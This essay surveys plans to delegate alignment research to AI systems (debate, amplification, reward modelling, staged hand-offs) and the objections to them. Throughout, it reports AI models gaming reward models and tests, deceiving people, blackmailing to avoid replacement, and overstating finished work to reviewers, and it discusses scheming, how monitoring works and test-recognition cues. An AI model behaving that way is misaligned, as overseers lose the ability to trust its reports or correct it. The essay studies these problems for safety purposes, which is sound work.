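Amplification strengthens the overseer by giving it helpers. Debate instead has two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system learns to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors stress that neither side has to argue for a falsehood and both may give the same answer.

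Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes are below a million and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. With perfect players, this method can in theory settle any question in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

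Irving and his co-authors ran one experiment, in which the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing agents chose six pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could not lie about the pixels, so this is a long way from a debate about whether an AI system is safe. Judges may prefer what they already believe, or fail to follow an argument that uses unfamiliar concepts. The team thought an honest admission of ignorance was harmless but a successful lie could be disastrous.

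Debate has a clear advantage for the chain because the system looking for flaws is as capable as the one that might be hiding them, so only the judge has to cope with a capability gap. But the honest side may have a much harder job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original proposal let the honest debater perform an exponentially long calculation, whose length can multiply with each small increase in the size of the problem. They designed new rules under which an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more computing time. This is a theoretical result about tasks that a debate can break into checkable steps, so it does not settle whether human judges would reach the truth in messier disputes.

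Recursive reward modelling is closer to ALBA. Developers train a model to predict how a user would judge an outcome, then train an agent to score well according to that model. When outcomes become too complicated for the user to judge alone, the previous agent helps. To train an AI system to write a novel, for instance, the user might rely on an assistant that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and comments on the characters. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel.

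An agent trained in this way can find solutions that the user and assistant would never have thought of, which is less likely with pure imitation. It can also find loopholes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating the judging model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. If the assistants forget to judge some aspect of the work, a new agent might also push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and his co-authors left open whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next. They wrote that if they could bound the errors, they could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy was aligned.

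### The objections to Christiano

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long criticism of Christiano's scheme, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky argued that good members do not guarantee a good team. He imagined kind and honest people who each operate one small part of a computing machine. If nobody understands what the whole machine is computing, their kindness can't affect the result. A large team of copies, each working for a day on a small part of a problem, might be in the same position. Yudkowsky doubted that workers who can learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, could invent an advanced optimisation method without running a larger program that they didn't understand and that might have aims of its own.

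Christiano agreed that a group of aligned agents can carry out an unaligned process, and said he had never argued otherwise. He thought that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever output wins the most approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do none of this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. This is more careful than claiming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole, but it requires a way to recognise the harmful kinds of optimisation inside a large team. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

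Yudkowsky also asked how quickly imitation loses its safety as it becomes less exact. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and he thought a slightly less intelligent version would probably be safe too. But an agent that people merely can't tell apart from the original could do anything people can't notice. For example, someone who asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily check that it works, but may miss that it also sends out secret radio signals.

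Christiano accepted that he could not rely on perfect imitation, which he considered implausible. He hoped that a more capable overseer with some view of the agent's internal reasoning would detect such hidden extras, and that separate methods would deal with rare failures. He said that both problems were hard, and that proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him that his approach was doomed. He also ruled out some safeguards that would slow a system down too much, because he thought that a method even ten times slower than its unsafe rivals would almost certainly fail. His mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee the step, which depends on solving several research problems, some of them unsolved when he wrote.

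An essay also titled *ALBA* questions whether "aligned" keeps its meaning as ability grows. A measure of success might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people can think of, but a more capable agent may reach circumstances nobody thought of, where the match was never established. Christiano considered this a reasonable doubt and a likely place for his approach to fail, although he thought being aligned at a given level of ability still had a plausible meaning.

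Yudkowsky's most basic objection was that a system able to imitate a person's judgement well enough to start the process would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano replied that the first assistants would be less capable than people and similar in kind to the AI systems that already existed. Before anyone tries to align a system with an IQ of 200, he wrote, they can produce an aligned one with an IQ of 199. Because developers train neural networks through many small adjustments, he expected ability to rise almost continuously. The gap between the best aligned system and the one in training would then always be small, unless Soares is right that abilities will at some point jump.

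## The case from delegation: good-enough AI researchers improve their successors

Christiano's scheme relies on a person's judgement, strengthened by AI helpers, in every round. In Leike's proposal, people would instead build one AI system that does alignment research at least as well as they do and aims for a good result. That system would then work out how to align the next one, including how to supervise it. It would not need to be a perfect overseer or know at the start how to align a superintelligence, just as new members of a research team don't start out knowing the answers.

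### Leike's minimal viable product

In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already worth using. Leike applied the term to alignment in a 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that share. An AI system that could do alignment research would extend the range of problems people can solve, and might later find a complete solution if one exists.

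Such a system would not need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many things at once. Leike also relied on the idea that judging is easier than inventing, and asked readers to imagine the best of 100 research ideas from a future language model, then the best of a million. The system could work without internet access, and could even withhold some of its knowledge as long as it was sometimes helpful. At the time, the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let a company turn money directly into alignment research.

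All this assumes that people can recognise a good idea. Leike accepted that, and added that if they can't do so even with AI help, they won't know to adopt a good proposal from a human colleague either. This is a fair point, but a human colleague offers a handful of proposals, while the one chosen from a million AI proposals is whichever most impresses the reviewer. If one idea in ten thousand is bad but would impress a reviewer, a million ideas will include about a hundred of these. One reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly objected that rewarding a system for strategies that look promising to reviewers also rewards strategies that fool them.

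Leike, by then at Anthropic, restated his argument in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. His goal was now a model that matched his own team at alignment research and that the team would trust more than themselves to do it well. He thought this goal was close. Claude wrote almost all of the team's research code, ran routine experiments mostly unaided and did most of the transcript reading. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models had passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up between 10% and 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

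He also had evidence that alignment could keep up. Earlier in 2025 he had been worried enough to write an internal memo, because models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people. He changed his mind after six months of results. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI agent tries to lure a model into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it faces shutdown unless it harms someone, and a separate model judges the response. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. A modest amount of extra training data nearly eliminated one family of misbehaviour, which included blackmail to avoid replacement.

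Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. Alignment research as a whole is such a task. He hoped to get round this because many parts of the field have measurable results, and because his colleagues spend only a small share of their time on decisions of taste. Models could also try many things and then replicate the most interesting findings until people had confidence in them. A reader replied that closely related models will repeat one another's mistakes, and that even the most measurable work involves small judgements throughout, such as which pattern in the data is worth mentioning. The audits were also Anthropic's tests of its own models, at the stage when Leike expects alignment to be easiest.

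### The frontier and the safety range

Leike wrote that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as they are could do it too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made the comparison more exact in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could first build an aligned researcher of human ability, which is no harder, and finish the work with its help. Delegation therefore works whenever the unaided route does, and it might work when the unaided route fails. Carlsmith also expects delegation to be faster. He points out that hardly anyone imagines people building a superintelligence without help from earlier AI systems, so it is natural to plan for alignment in the same way.

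This comparison can't show that either route works. Carlsmith says that if neither does, people could decide never to build a superintelligence, or look for an enhanced form of human labour, such as a detailed computer emulation of a human brain.

Carlsmith thinks a system able to do alignment research will probably exist in time. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of expert-level alignment research, and it would eventually need to align its own successors. Somebody would therefore have had a suitable system for a while before any escape. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on handing over safety work, is a little less sure. He considers it unlikely but possible that an AI could take over before it had every skill that safety work requires. Carlsmith worries more that a developer will have a system that could do good research but fail to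 get that research out of it. The system might be scheming, for example, or the field might be too young to supply enough examples of good work for it to learn from.

Carlsmith describes the whole problem in terms of a capability frontier and a safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful system a developer has built. The safety range is the range of ability within which the developer knows how to make a system safe. The frontier has to stay within the safety range all the way to superintelligence.

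AI labour can raise both levels. In the capabilities feedback loop, better systems speed up the work of building better systems. In the safety feedback loop, systems that people can use safely help them handle the next ones safely, through alignment research, better risk measurement and better ways to coordinate a slowdown. Carlsmith worries most about cases where the capabilities loop accelerates sharply while safety work still depends on a small number of people, who work slowly compared with AI.

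Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier is at 10 and the safety range at 12, and that each rises by one a month when people do the work. If AI labour triples the speed of capability research and nobody uses it for safety, the frontier catches up with the safety range after one month. If AI labour also doubles the speed of safety research, the frontier catches up after two months. The frontier stays within the safety range only if safety research also triples in speed or the developer holds the frontier back. Even a large speedup in safety research can therefore be too small if capability research speeds up more.

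The capabilities loop already gets clearer feedback than the alignment loop, and Greenblatt added on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies are trying especially hard to make their systems good at AI research. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system very like his minimal product might speed up AI progress in general more than alignment, but he expected the automation of machine-learning research to happen anyway. That answers the charge that his plan would cause the problem, though the developer would still have to keep alignment from falling behind capabilities.

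### When AI researchers might be safer than human ones

People could let Carlsmith's automated researcher work without interruption, evaluate its results as they arrived and step in only when they found a problem, so using it does not imply a hand-off. Clymer considered the later decision of whether to let AI systems carry on once human oversight has little effect on safety.

Companies are already moving towards that point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. It concludes that AI agents are close to doing all of the work, while people still set the broad direction and make the major decisions on training and release. Review is between the two in how much AI does. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts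 of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, which the report estimates is about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. These figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour. Companies publish much less about how they check the quality of the agents' research.

A developer handing over to an AI system could give it the entire remaining job, including building a safe superintelligence. The developer could instead ask only for a more capable successor that deserves the same trust, which would later have to produce its own successor. Clymer also considered asking a system whether to trust it with either job. He compared these options to a chief executive hiring a project manager, hiring a recruiter to find one, or asking a reliable friend who thinks he himself would suit the post.

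A single hand-off requires people to judge a system for a job that extends far beyond anything they could test. In a series of hand-offs, each system has a smaller job that is closer to its tests, and a system more able than any person judges the next one. A series also has more places to fail. Clymer thought it was the most promising plan he knew of for maintaining safety up to superintelligence. Time might be short, but six months of work at ten times human speed would equal five years of human research.

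Clymer set two conditions for any hand-off. The capability condition requires the agents to be better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the job, including technical research, anticipating the effects of their own actions and noticing where they might be wrong. Developers could check this much as employers check applicants, by questioning the agents at length and watching them in daily work. They could also remove a couple of years of research from the agents' training data to see whether the agents can rediscover it. Clymer expected this condition to be fairly easy to establish, since it concerns only behavior that developers can observe.

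*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* provides some evidence on this argument. The best methods that Claude-based agents found for removing a known fault outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Anthropic reports that the best method also stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. But the people supplied only one-shot ideas, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could do with months to test and revise them. The study also tested only one of the skills on Clymer's list, and people had already identified the fault.

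Clymer expected the trust condition to be harder to verify. Agents meet it if they are about as safe as they appeared to be in testing, and will stay at least as safe as human researchers until the job is done. Clymer reasoned that if agents behave well in tests that resemble the job, a sudden change for the worse would be odd unless an intelligent adversary caused it. The adversary might be an outsider who manipulates the agents or has tampered with their training data, or it might be the agents themselves, if they had only been pretending to be safe. A developer who can rule out these possibilities, and whose tests resemble the job closely enough, has a good case for trusting the agents. But nobody can run a test that resembles several years of research, so Clymer relied instead on the inductive argument that agents who start out safe will keep extending their own tests.

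The bar for delegating to AI researchers is lower than it sounds, because human researchers are not especially well aligned with society either. Clymer described them as partly trying to do a good job and partly seeking the approval of their peers. They can leak secrets, poison training data, collude with a misaligned AI or stop paying attention to alarms, so keeping them in charge is not automatically the safe choice. But institutions have had a long time to learn how people go wrong, and salaries, reputations and courts rely on motives we understand. Clymer agreed that developers should test AI agents much more strictly than people, since an agent could have a serious kind of flaw that nobody has seen in a human.

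### The Basin of Good Deference

Clymer compares AI researchers with the people they replace, while Greenblatt focuses more on how they affect their successors. He defines deferring to AI systems as letting them do virtually all the work of aligning more capable systems, handle outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. He mostly considers a developer in a hurry, though he would much prefer one with more time. For most of the essay he assumes that the first systems are not scheming, which removes a large part of the difficulty.

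Greenblatt describes a system as being in the Basin of Good Deference if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that its successors are even more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. He doubts that corrigibility in Christiano's sense is enough alone, because the work involves too many decisions that instructions don't cover.

Suppose a developer tells an obedient AI system to manage the risks from AI and keep people in control, and the system sincerely wants to do so. It still has to decide how much time to spend on alignment before it trains a more capable successor, whether a rival's progress justifies taking a risk, and how hard to lobby a government. It could obey its instructions perfectly and still make a fatal mistake about when to train the successor. It can ask people for advice at first, but they may eventually be too slow to help. Greenblatt uses "wisdom"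 mostly to mean good judgement on such questions.

Scale makes this harder. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working together for months, each perhaps fifty times as fast as a person. The copies could talk one another into a delusion, as in Clymer's example of identical copies, even if none of them had bad intentions.

Greenblatt admits that nobody knows how good the first system has to be. His working target is judgement and research skill that match the best human experts, and intentions roughly as good as those of a group of decent safety researchers. But those experts disagree about almost everything important. Greenblatt thinks that poor judgement within the range of thoughtful experts might make the work several times slower without ruining it, and that large amounts of AI labour could settle many disputes by experiment. He would accept the judgement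 of Soares, or of several people who profoundly disagree with Soares. This seems too relaxed, because if Soares is right that abilities may suddenly outpace alignment, a system that holds the opposite view could take an irreversible step before any experiment corrected that view.

Greenblatt would hand over to a system only slightly above the minimum ability for the job. He expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and a weaker one would do less damage if stolen. He also sees little to gain from waiting for a faster system. A system no cleverer than top human experts might already run more than thirty times as fast as they do. People would need at least a few months before the hand-off to work out how to make deference safe, so it would make little difference to the total time whether the AI then worked at 20 or 500 times human speed. Once in charge,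 the first system could also spend a long time considering whether to hand over to a more capable one.

He is also suspicious of the motives for waiting. Developers may want to keep increasing capability and cite safety as the reason, while putting off preparation for a hand-off because it sounds more frightening. He would rather they speed up progress on the skills that safety work needs, so that a system qualifies for a hand-off earlier.

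Greenblatt wants a system with the judgement of the best experts and as little general ability as possible, and these two demands are in tension. If expert judgement requires learning from a few examples as efficiently as an expert does, then any system with that judgement could train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he is not confident, and he says the possibility that it does makes the whole proposal look substantially less attractive.

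If the basin doesn't exist, AI systems could still take over other tasks, but people would need another way to end the process, perhaps a pause of several decades for human research. Greenblatt worries more about getting into the basin. Developers can't test the riskiest parts of the job, such as building a smarter AI, because the tests would be too dangerous. After a weak start, the AI systems might also improve themselves too slowly and run out of time. Redwood Research's essay estimates a better than 90% chance of success given about a month, but that assumes a good start.

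Pistillo and colleagues use the term "misalignment cycle" for the reverse process, in which sabotage by one generation of agents makes the next one misaligned too. Greenblatt would agree that scheming systems are outside the basin. Systems in between are harder to place, because one that means well but has poor judgment could also produce worse successors.

### Hiring for a job you don't know how to do

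Critics compare delegation to hiring for a job you don't know how to do. An employer who knows nothing about a field can't tell an expert from a confident fraud, and may never find out which one they hired.

Clymer thought this comparison misleading. Ordinary employers can't delegate to people who share all their skills and knowledge of the situation, but AI researchers would have all the skills and knowledge of the human researchers and more. He asked readers to imagine delegating to the best researchers they know, whom they might well trust more than themselves. He argued that developers would come to see their agents this way because the agents would repeatedly prove them wrong.

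Part of the reply is convincing. The bakery owner couldn't judge an accountant because she had never learned accounting, whereas alignment researchers would, at least at first, be judging work in their own field. Being repeatedly corrected by someone is also a good reason to defer to them. Chess players came to trust chess programs this way, because games have clear results and the programs won.

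But an agent can prove a person wrong only where evidence can settle the question, as when an experiment contradicts a researcher's prediction. A judgement that a system more capable than any before it will be safe can't be tested this way until the system is in use, when the answer may come too late. On such questions, the people working with an agent could be unable to tell whether it is right or merely persuasive.

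In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Greenblatt described working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often claimed to have finished when they hadn't, and played down problems. When he used a separate copy as a reviewer, it sometimes accepted from the write-ups that the work was complete, occasionally even after he had told it to look for exactly the kind of cheating involved. His use was unusual, and he thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work.

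Better training might stop AIs from overselling their work and still leave the danger. Dai suspects that an AI that tries hard to solve alignment but isn't good enough could be a more serious problem than one that doesn't try very hard, because people notice laziness and exaggeration even on easy tasks, while an honest system's mistakes on hard tasks may look right to everyone, including the system. Developers will see their agents outperform them mainly on problems where success is visible, and will have to assume the agents are also better on problems where it isn't.

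## The objection that errors in AI safety research go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues extend a concern like Dai's into an argument against the whole chain. They worry that agents with no hidden aims could produce a large body of research that survives extensive human checks and strongly but wrongly suggests that the next system is safe. They set aside sabotage by scheming agents and rounds that fail openly.

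### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks are easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call a task crisp if experts can verify the answer, as with a proof or the code for an experiment. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy, because reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks are a problem mainly when human judgement is systematically flawed, so that people tend to make the same mistake and asking more people doesn't help. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, since nobody can write down exact rules for it, but people do it reliably and can train a machine to do the same.

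Because alignment research has to work with proxies, it depends on tasks whose results are hard to check. Suppose agents deliberately train a small model to lie about one subject, then build a tool that detects the lies from the model's internal activity 98% of the time. That figure is precise, but the developer wants to know whether the tool would detect lying in Agent N+1, which is far larger and would have learned to lie in some other way, if it lies at all. Nobody can check the answer to that question, and it is just as hard to check an estimate of risk that combines many such results or a decision about which lines of research deserve more effort. Even an agent that only tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to read the transcript.

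Whole fields have made errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, with little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics corrected the error because physicists kept testing their ideas, and Bowkis and colleagues note that fields with weaker tests, such as psychology, correct their errors less reliably.

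Deploying a dangerous system is the test that would expose a false assessment of its safety. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute describes this difficulty in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safer but less informative.

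Developers who want an AI that makes money can move fairly smoothly between these extremes by training it to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a company. Each step gives better feedback, but carries financial and legal risks that a reckless company might accept. Alignment may have no such path, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence to learn from the result. Developers can safely ask reviewers whether research looks good, but the answers may be a poor guide to whether it is good.

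### Why an agent's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make errors of judgement, so an objection to automating research depends on AI errors being worse or harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this, the most important being that AIs are trained on human approval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's research contains 90 clumsy errors, of which reviewers catch nine in ten, and ten subtle errors, of which they catch one in ten. The reviewers find 82 errors and miss 18. The developers then train the agent to avoid whatever reviewers object to, until the clumsy errors disappear. The reviewers now find one of the ten remaining errors and miss nine. The research has improved, with half as many undetected errors as before, but reviewers who judge by the errors they find will think it has improved 82-fold. If the training also teaches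 the agent to present weak results more persuasively, the number of undetected errors could rise.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test. A reviewer might not think to check for that. Language models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would notice. Reviewers also catch fewer errors when they have to review a lot of work quickly. Once agents work in concepts that people can't follow, human review will find no errors.

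These reasons show that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research, which is all Bowkis and colleagues claim. The reasons don't show how many more, and AI reviewers might offset part of the disadvantage by checking details that no person has time for. Replying to a similar criticism of his own plan, Leike said he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice and correct for mistakes the models share. He also thinks most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter much. Both replies apply better to the early rounds than to the later ones, when the agents will also be deciding which results are important.

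### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can fail even if every paper in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, such as the persona selection model, which is roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining.

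In an example with invented numbers, the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each of ten papers, taken alone, halves the odds. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the odds to 1 to 4,096, a chance of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that each paper reports a test that would certainly expose a scheming agent if the shared theory is right, and would never expose one if the theory is wrong. The theory has an even chance of being right. Agent N+1 passes the first test, which halves the odds that it is scheming to 1 to 8, a chance of about 11%. Passing the other nine tests doesn't lower that chance, because a scheming agent could pass the first test only if the theory is wrong, and then it would pass the rest too.

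There are many possibilities between these two. In each row of the table, every theory has an even chance of being right, and the ten papers are divided evenly among the theories.

| Separate theories behind the ten papers | Chance of scheming that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 11% |

A developer willing to accept a 1% risk should deploy if the papers rest on five theories but not if they rest on two, so miscounting the theories is enough to produce the wrong decision. More papers on the same theory don't lower the risk, but better grounds for believing the theory do. If the theory had a 90% chance of being right, a single passed test would bring the risk down to 2.4%, and a thousand more would not lower it further.

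In practice the developer doesn't have a list of theories. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the papers share methods that may never be stated as assumptions. Checking the papers in pairs isn't enough. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they matched as a third result, each pair of results is independent, but any two results determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues point out that bodies of research can have dependencies like this. A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but would then be relying on the agent's choice.

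One reader of the paper compared the problem with the pricing of mortgage-based investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated how often loans would default together using data from years when house prices only rose. Their models looked sound until prices fell, and then they were all wrong at the same time.

Another reader doubted that overconfidence would be the main result, arguing that people will know some AI research is sloppy but not which parts, and so will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then count for only as much as a few thousand human ones, and the main loss would be in productivity. This is plausible for cautious people. In the illustration, a reviewer who let each of the ten AI papers cut the odds by only a tenth would put the risk at 8%, not far from the correct 11%. But agents can write a hundred papers as easily as ten, and after a hundred the same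 reviewer would put the risk below one in 100,000, when it should still be 11%. A reviewer therefore has to discount the evidence as a whole, which requires estimating how much the papers have in common.

### Garbage in, garbage out

An older form of the objection concerns what agents learn from people. Clymer, who disagrees with it, summarised it in early 2025 in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* and credited it to Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another researcher sceptical of automated alignment. On this view, people want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgement of such work will learn their mistakes and repeat them. Grading alignment research is easier than inventing it, but perhaps not by much. For example, people who followed Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 argument about how suddenly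 AI would advance could see that both made reasonable points, but couldn't tell who was right. In Yudkowsky's own version, which Carlsmith quotes, an audience can't settle this argument between two honest humans, and then has to judge arguments from alien minds that may be lying.

Clymer replied that developers could grade how agents reason instead of whether they reach the right conclusion, which he called training for truth-seeking. Developers would give agents research questions and score how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether to legalise guns. They would also train several agents under slightly different conditions to form what Clymer called a parliament of advisers. When developers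 faced a question like whether to deploy a model, the parliament would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate and return a combined answer.

This can work even if people's beliefs about alignment are wrong, as long as they can recognise good steps towards better ones. Clymer's standard is also relative, as it was in his argument about handing over safety work. The agents have to reach better conclusions than people would have, which they can do even if they keep some human biases. He admitted that the method fails if the agents are badly misaligned, for example if they mainly want approval, because they would seek the truth only as long as it earned them good scores.

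This is a good answer to the claim that agents can never be better than their teachers, since students often outgrow teachers who taught them how to weigh evidence. It is a weaker answer to Bowkis and colleagues, because researchers could weigh the evidence perfectly in each of the ten papers in their example and still rely on the shared theory. Members of a parliament who had almost the same training would probably share that theory too.

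One of Clymer's readers wrote that critics who call AI research "slop" mean work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work, and that finding an AI's mistakes in difficult mathematics can take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that developers would train agents to look for such flaws, and that the agents would find them insofar as people can identify subtle mistakes. This answer doesn't cover flaws that people consistently miss. Another reader thought that an agent would be able to tell original research from questions its graders already understood, unless developers removed so much of its knowledge that it became much less useful.

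### Which research people can check

Carlsmith narrows the problem by sorting research according to how people can check it. They can check much of it by experiment, including most of the alignment research that companies now do, and some of it by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls the rest conceptual research. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they never get to see the answer, as in much of philosophy and futurism. The category depends on how people check the work, not on the kind of thinking it takes, so it excludes Einstein's relativity, a great conceptual advance that made testable predictions.

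Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly good record of judging experiments and proofs and a much weaker record on conceptual questions, where disagreements persist. Some alignment research is conceptual in his sense, including untested plans, accounts of how AI could go wrong and overall arguments that a system is safe. He counts the original papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual, because nobody could test the proposals properly when they appeared. Formal work can also be partly conceptual. A computer can check a proof that a system is honest under some definition, but people still have to argue about whether the definition captures what they mean by honesty.

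Carlsmith proposes to automate the checkable research first, and to use much of it to find better ways of checking the rest. AI agents could run many experiments on oversight methods, study how models trained on work that is easy to grade behave on work that is hard to grade, and improve the tools for examining models' internals. Such research would let people judge a conceptual argument partly by judging the system that produced it, much as they trust a colleague partly because they know how the colleague works. He notes that Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about checking most alignment research, makes an exception for the study of models' internals, because people can see whether its results are good.

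The proposal would be circular if developers needed a great deal of AI-produced conceptual work to build the first trustworthy AI researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't. But he accepts that any safety case for that first system will be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into one assessment of risk. The ten papers illustrate this task. People could do it themselves in the first round, when there is less evidence and they understand it, but the difficulty recurs with every successor.

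A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a problem that also affects checkable research. If a researcher asks an agent whether a paper is missing an important idea and the agent names one, the researcher can usually check it. If the agent answers that the paper looks fine, the researcher has nothing to check. Carlsmith replied that every science has this problem, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But his essay had already given a reason to doubt that the solution would come in time, because other sciences may be automated only after AI has begun to speed up its own development, when little time remains for alignment.

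Bowkis and colleagues describe gaps in the tools Carlsmith wants to improve. Debate and amplification break a question into smaller ones, but some of these still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about Agent N+1. Existing versions also assume that the answers are easy to combine. In a debate, the conclusion holds if every step of the argument does. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing version does this satisfactorily.

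Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing. Developers would need either a theory of when such skills carry over or a way to grade the hard task directly, and direct grading would leave little need for the easier tasks.

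### Tests with known answers

Researchers can investigate much of this dispute experimentally, using tasks that the agent's supervisors can't judge well but whose answers somebody else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such tasks. Non-experts can supervise agents on questions that an expert can settle, and the expert can then see what the supervisors missed. Researchers can also use projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that an answer exists but the model has never seen it.

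An agent could, for example, take over such a project halfway through, using its notes, code and meeting records, and researchers could compare its work with the human team's. They could also test how agents combine related evidence by having them forecast sets of events that depend on one another. In another proposed exercise, one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. Bowkis and colleagues also propose training agents to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer results to combine.

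The closest thing so far to a withheld-answer test came in August, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers from the AI Security Institute, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model credits for each question, and the original papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model, had a similar result.

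These faults were easy to see, which matters for the undetected-error argument. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors raised later, though the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So at this level of ability, reviewers can still catch the failures. But the human reviewers had spent months on the same question, which is about the best preparation a reviewer could have, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A busier reader might have accepted the negative results from small datasets that the agents presented as substantive findings. The experiment covered only two questions, and neither required judging whether a system was safe.

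Other results since May suggest when agents need that kind of reviewer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites Bowkis and colleagues and deliberately covers only faults that existing benchmarks can measure. The agents' fixes didn't carry over to other tests when the agents worked to improve their score on a single benchmark, but did when they had to improve three to five benchmarks from different sources at once. This is a small, practical example of the value of independent evidence.

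*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can find where a system has gamed its measure of success. Current agents did not do this well enough, which is discouraging for any plan in which agents review one another's work.

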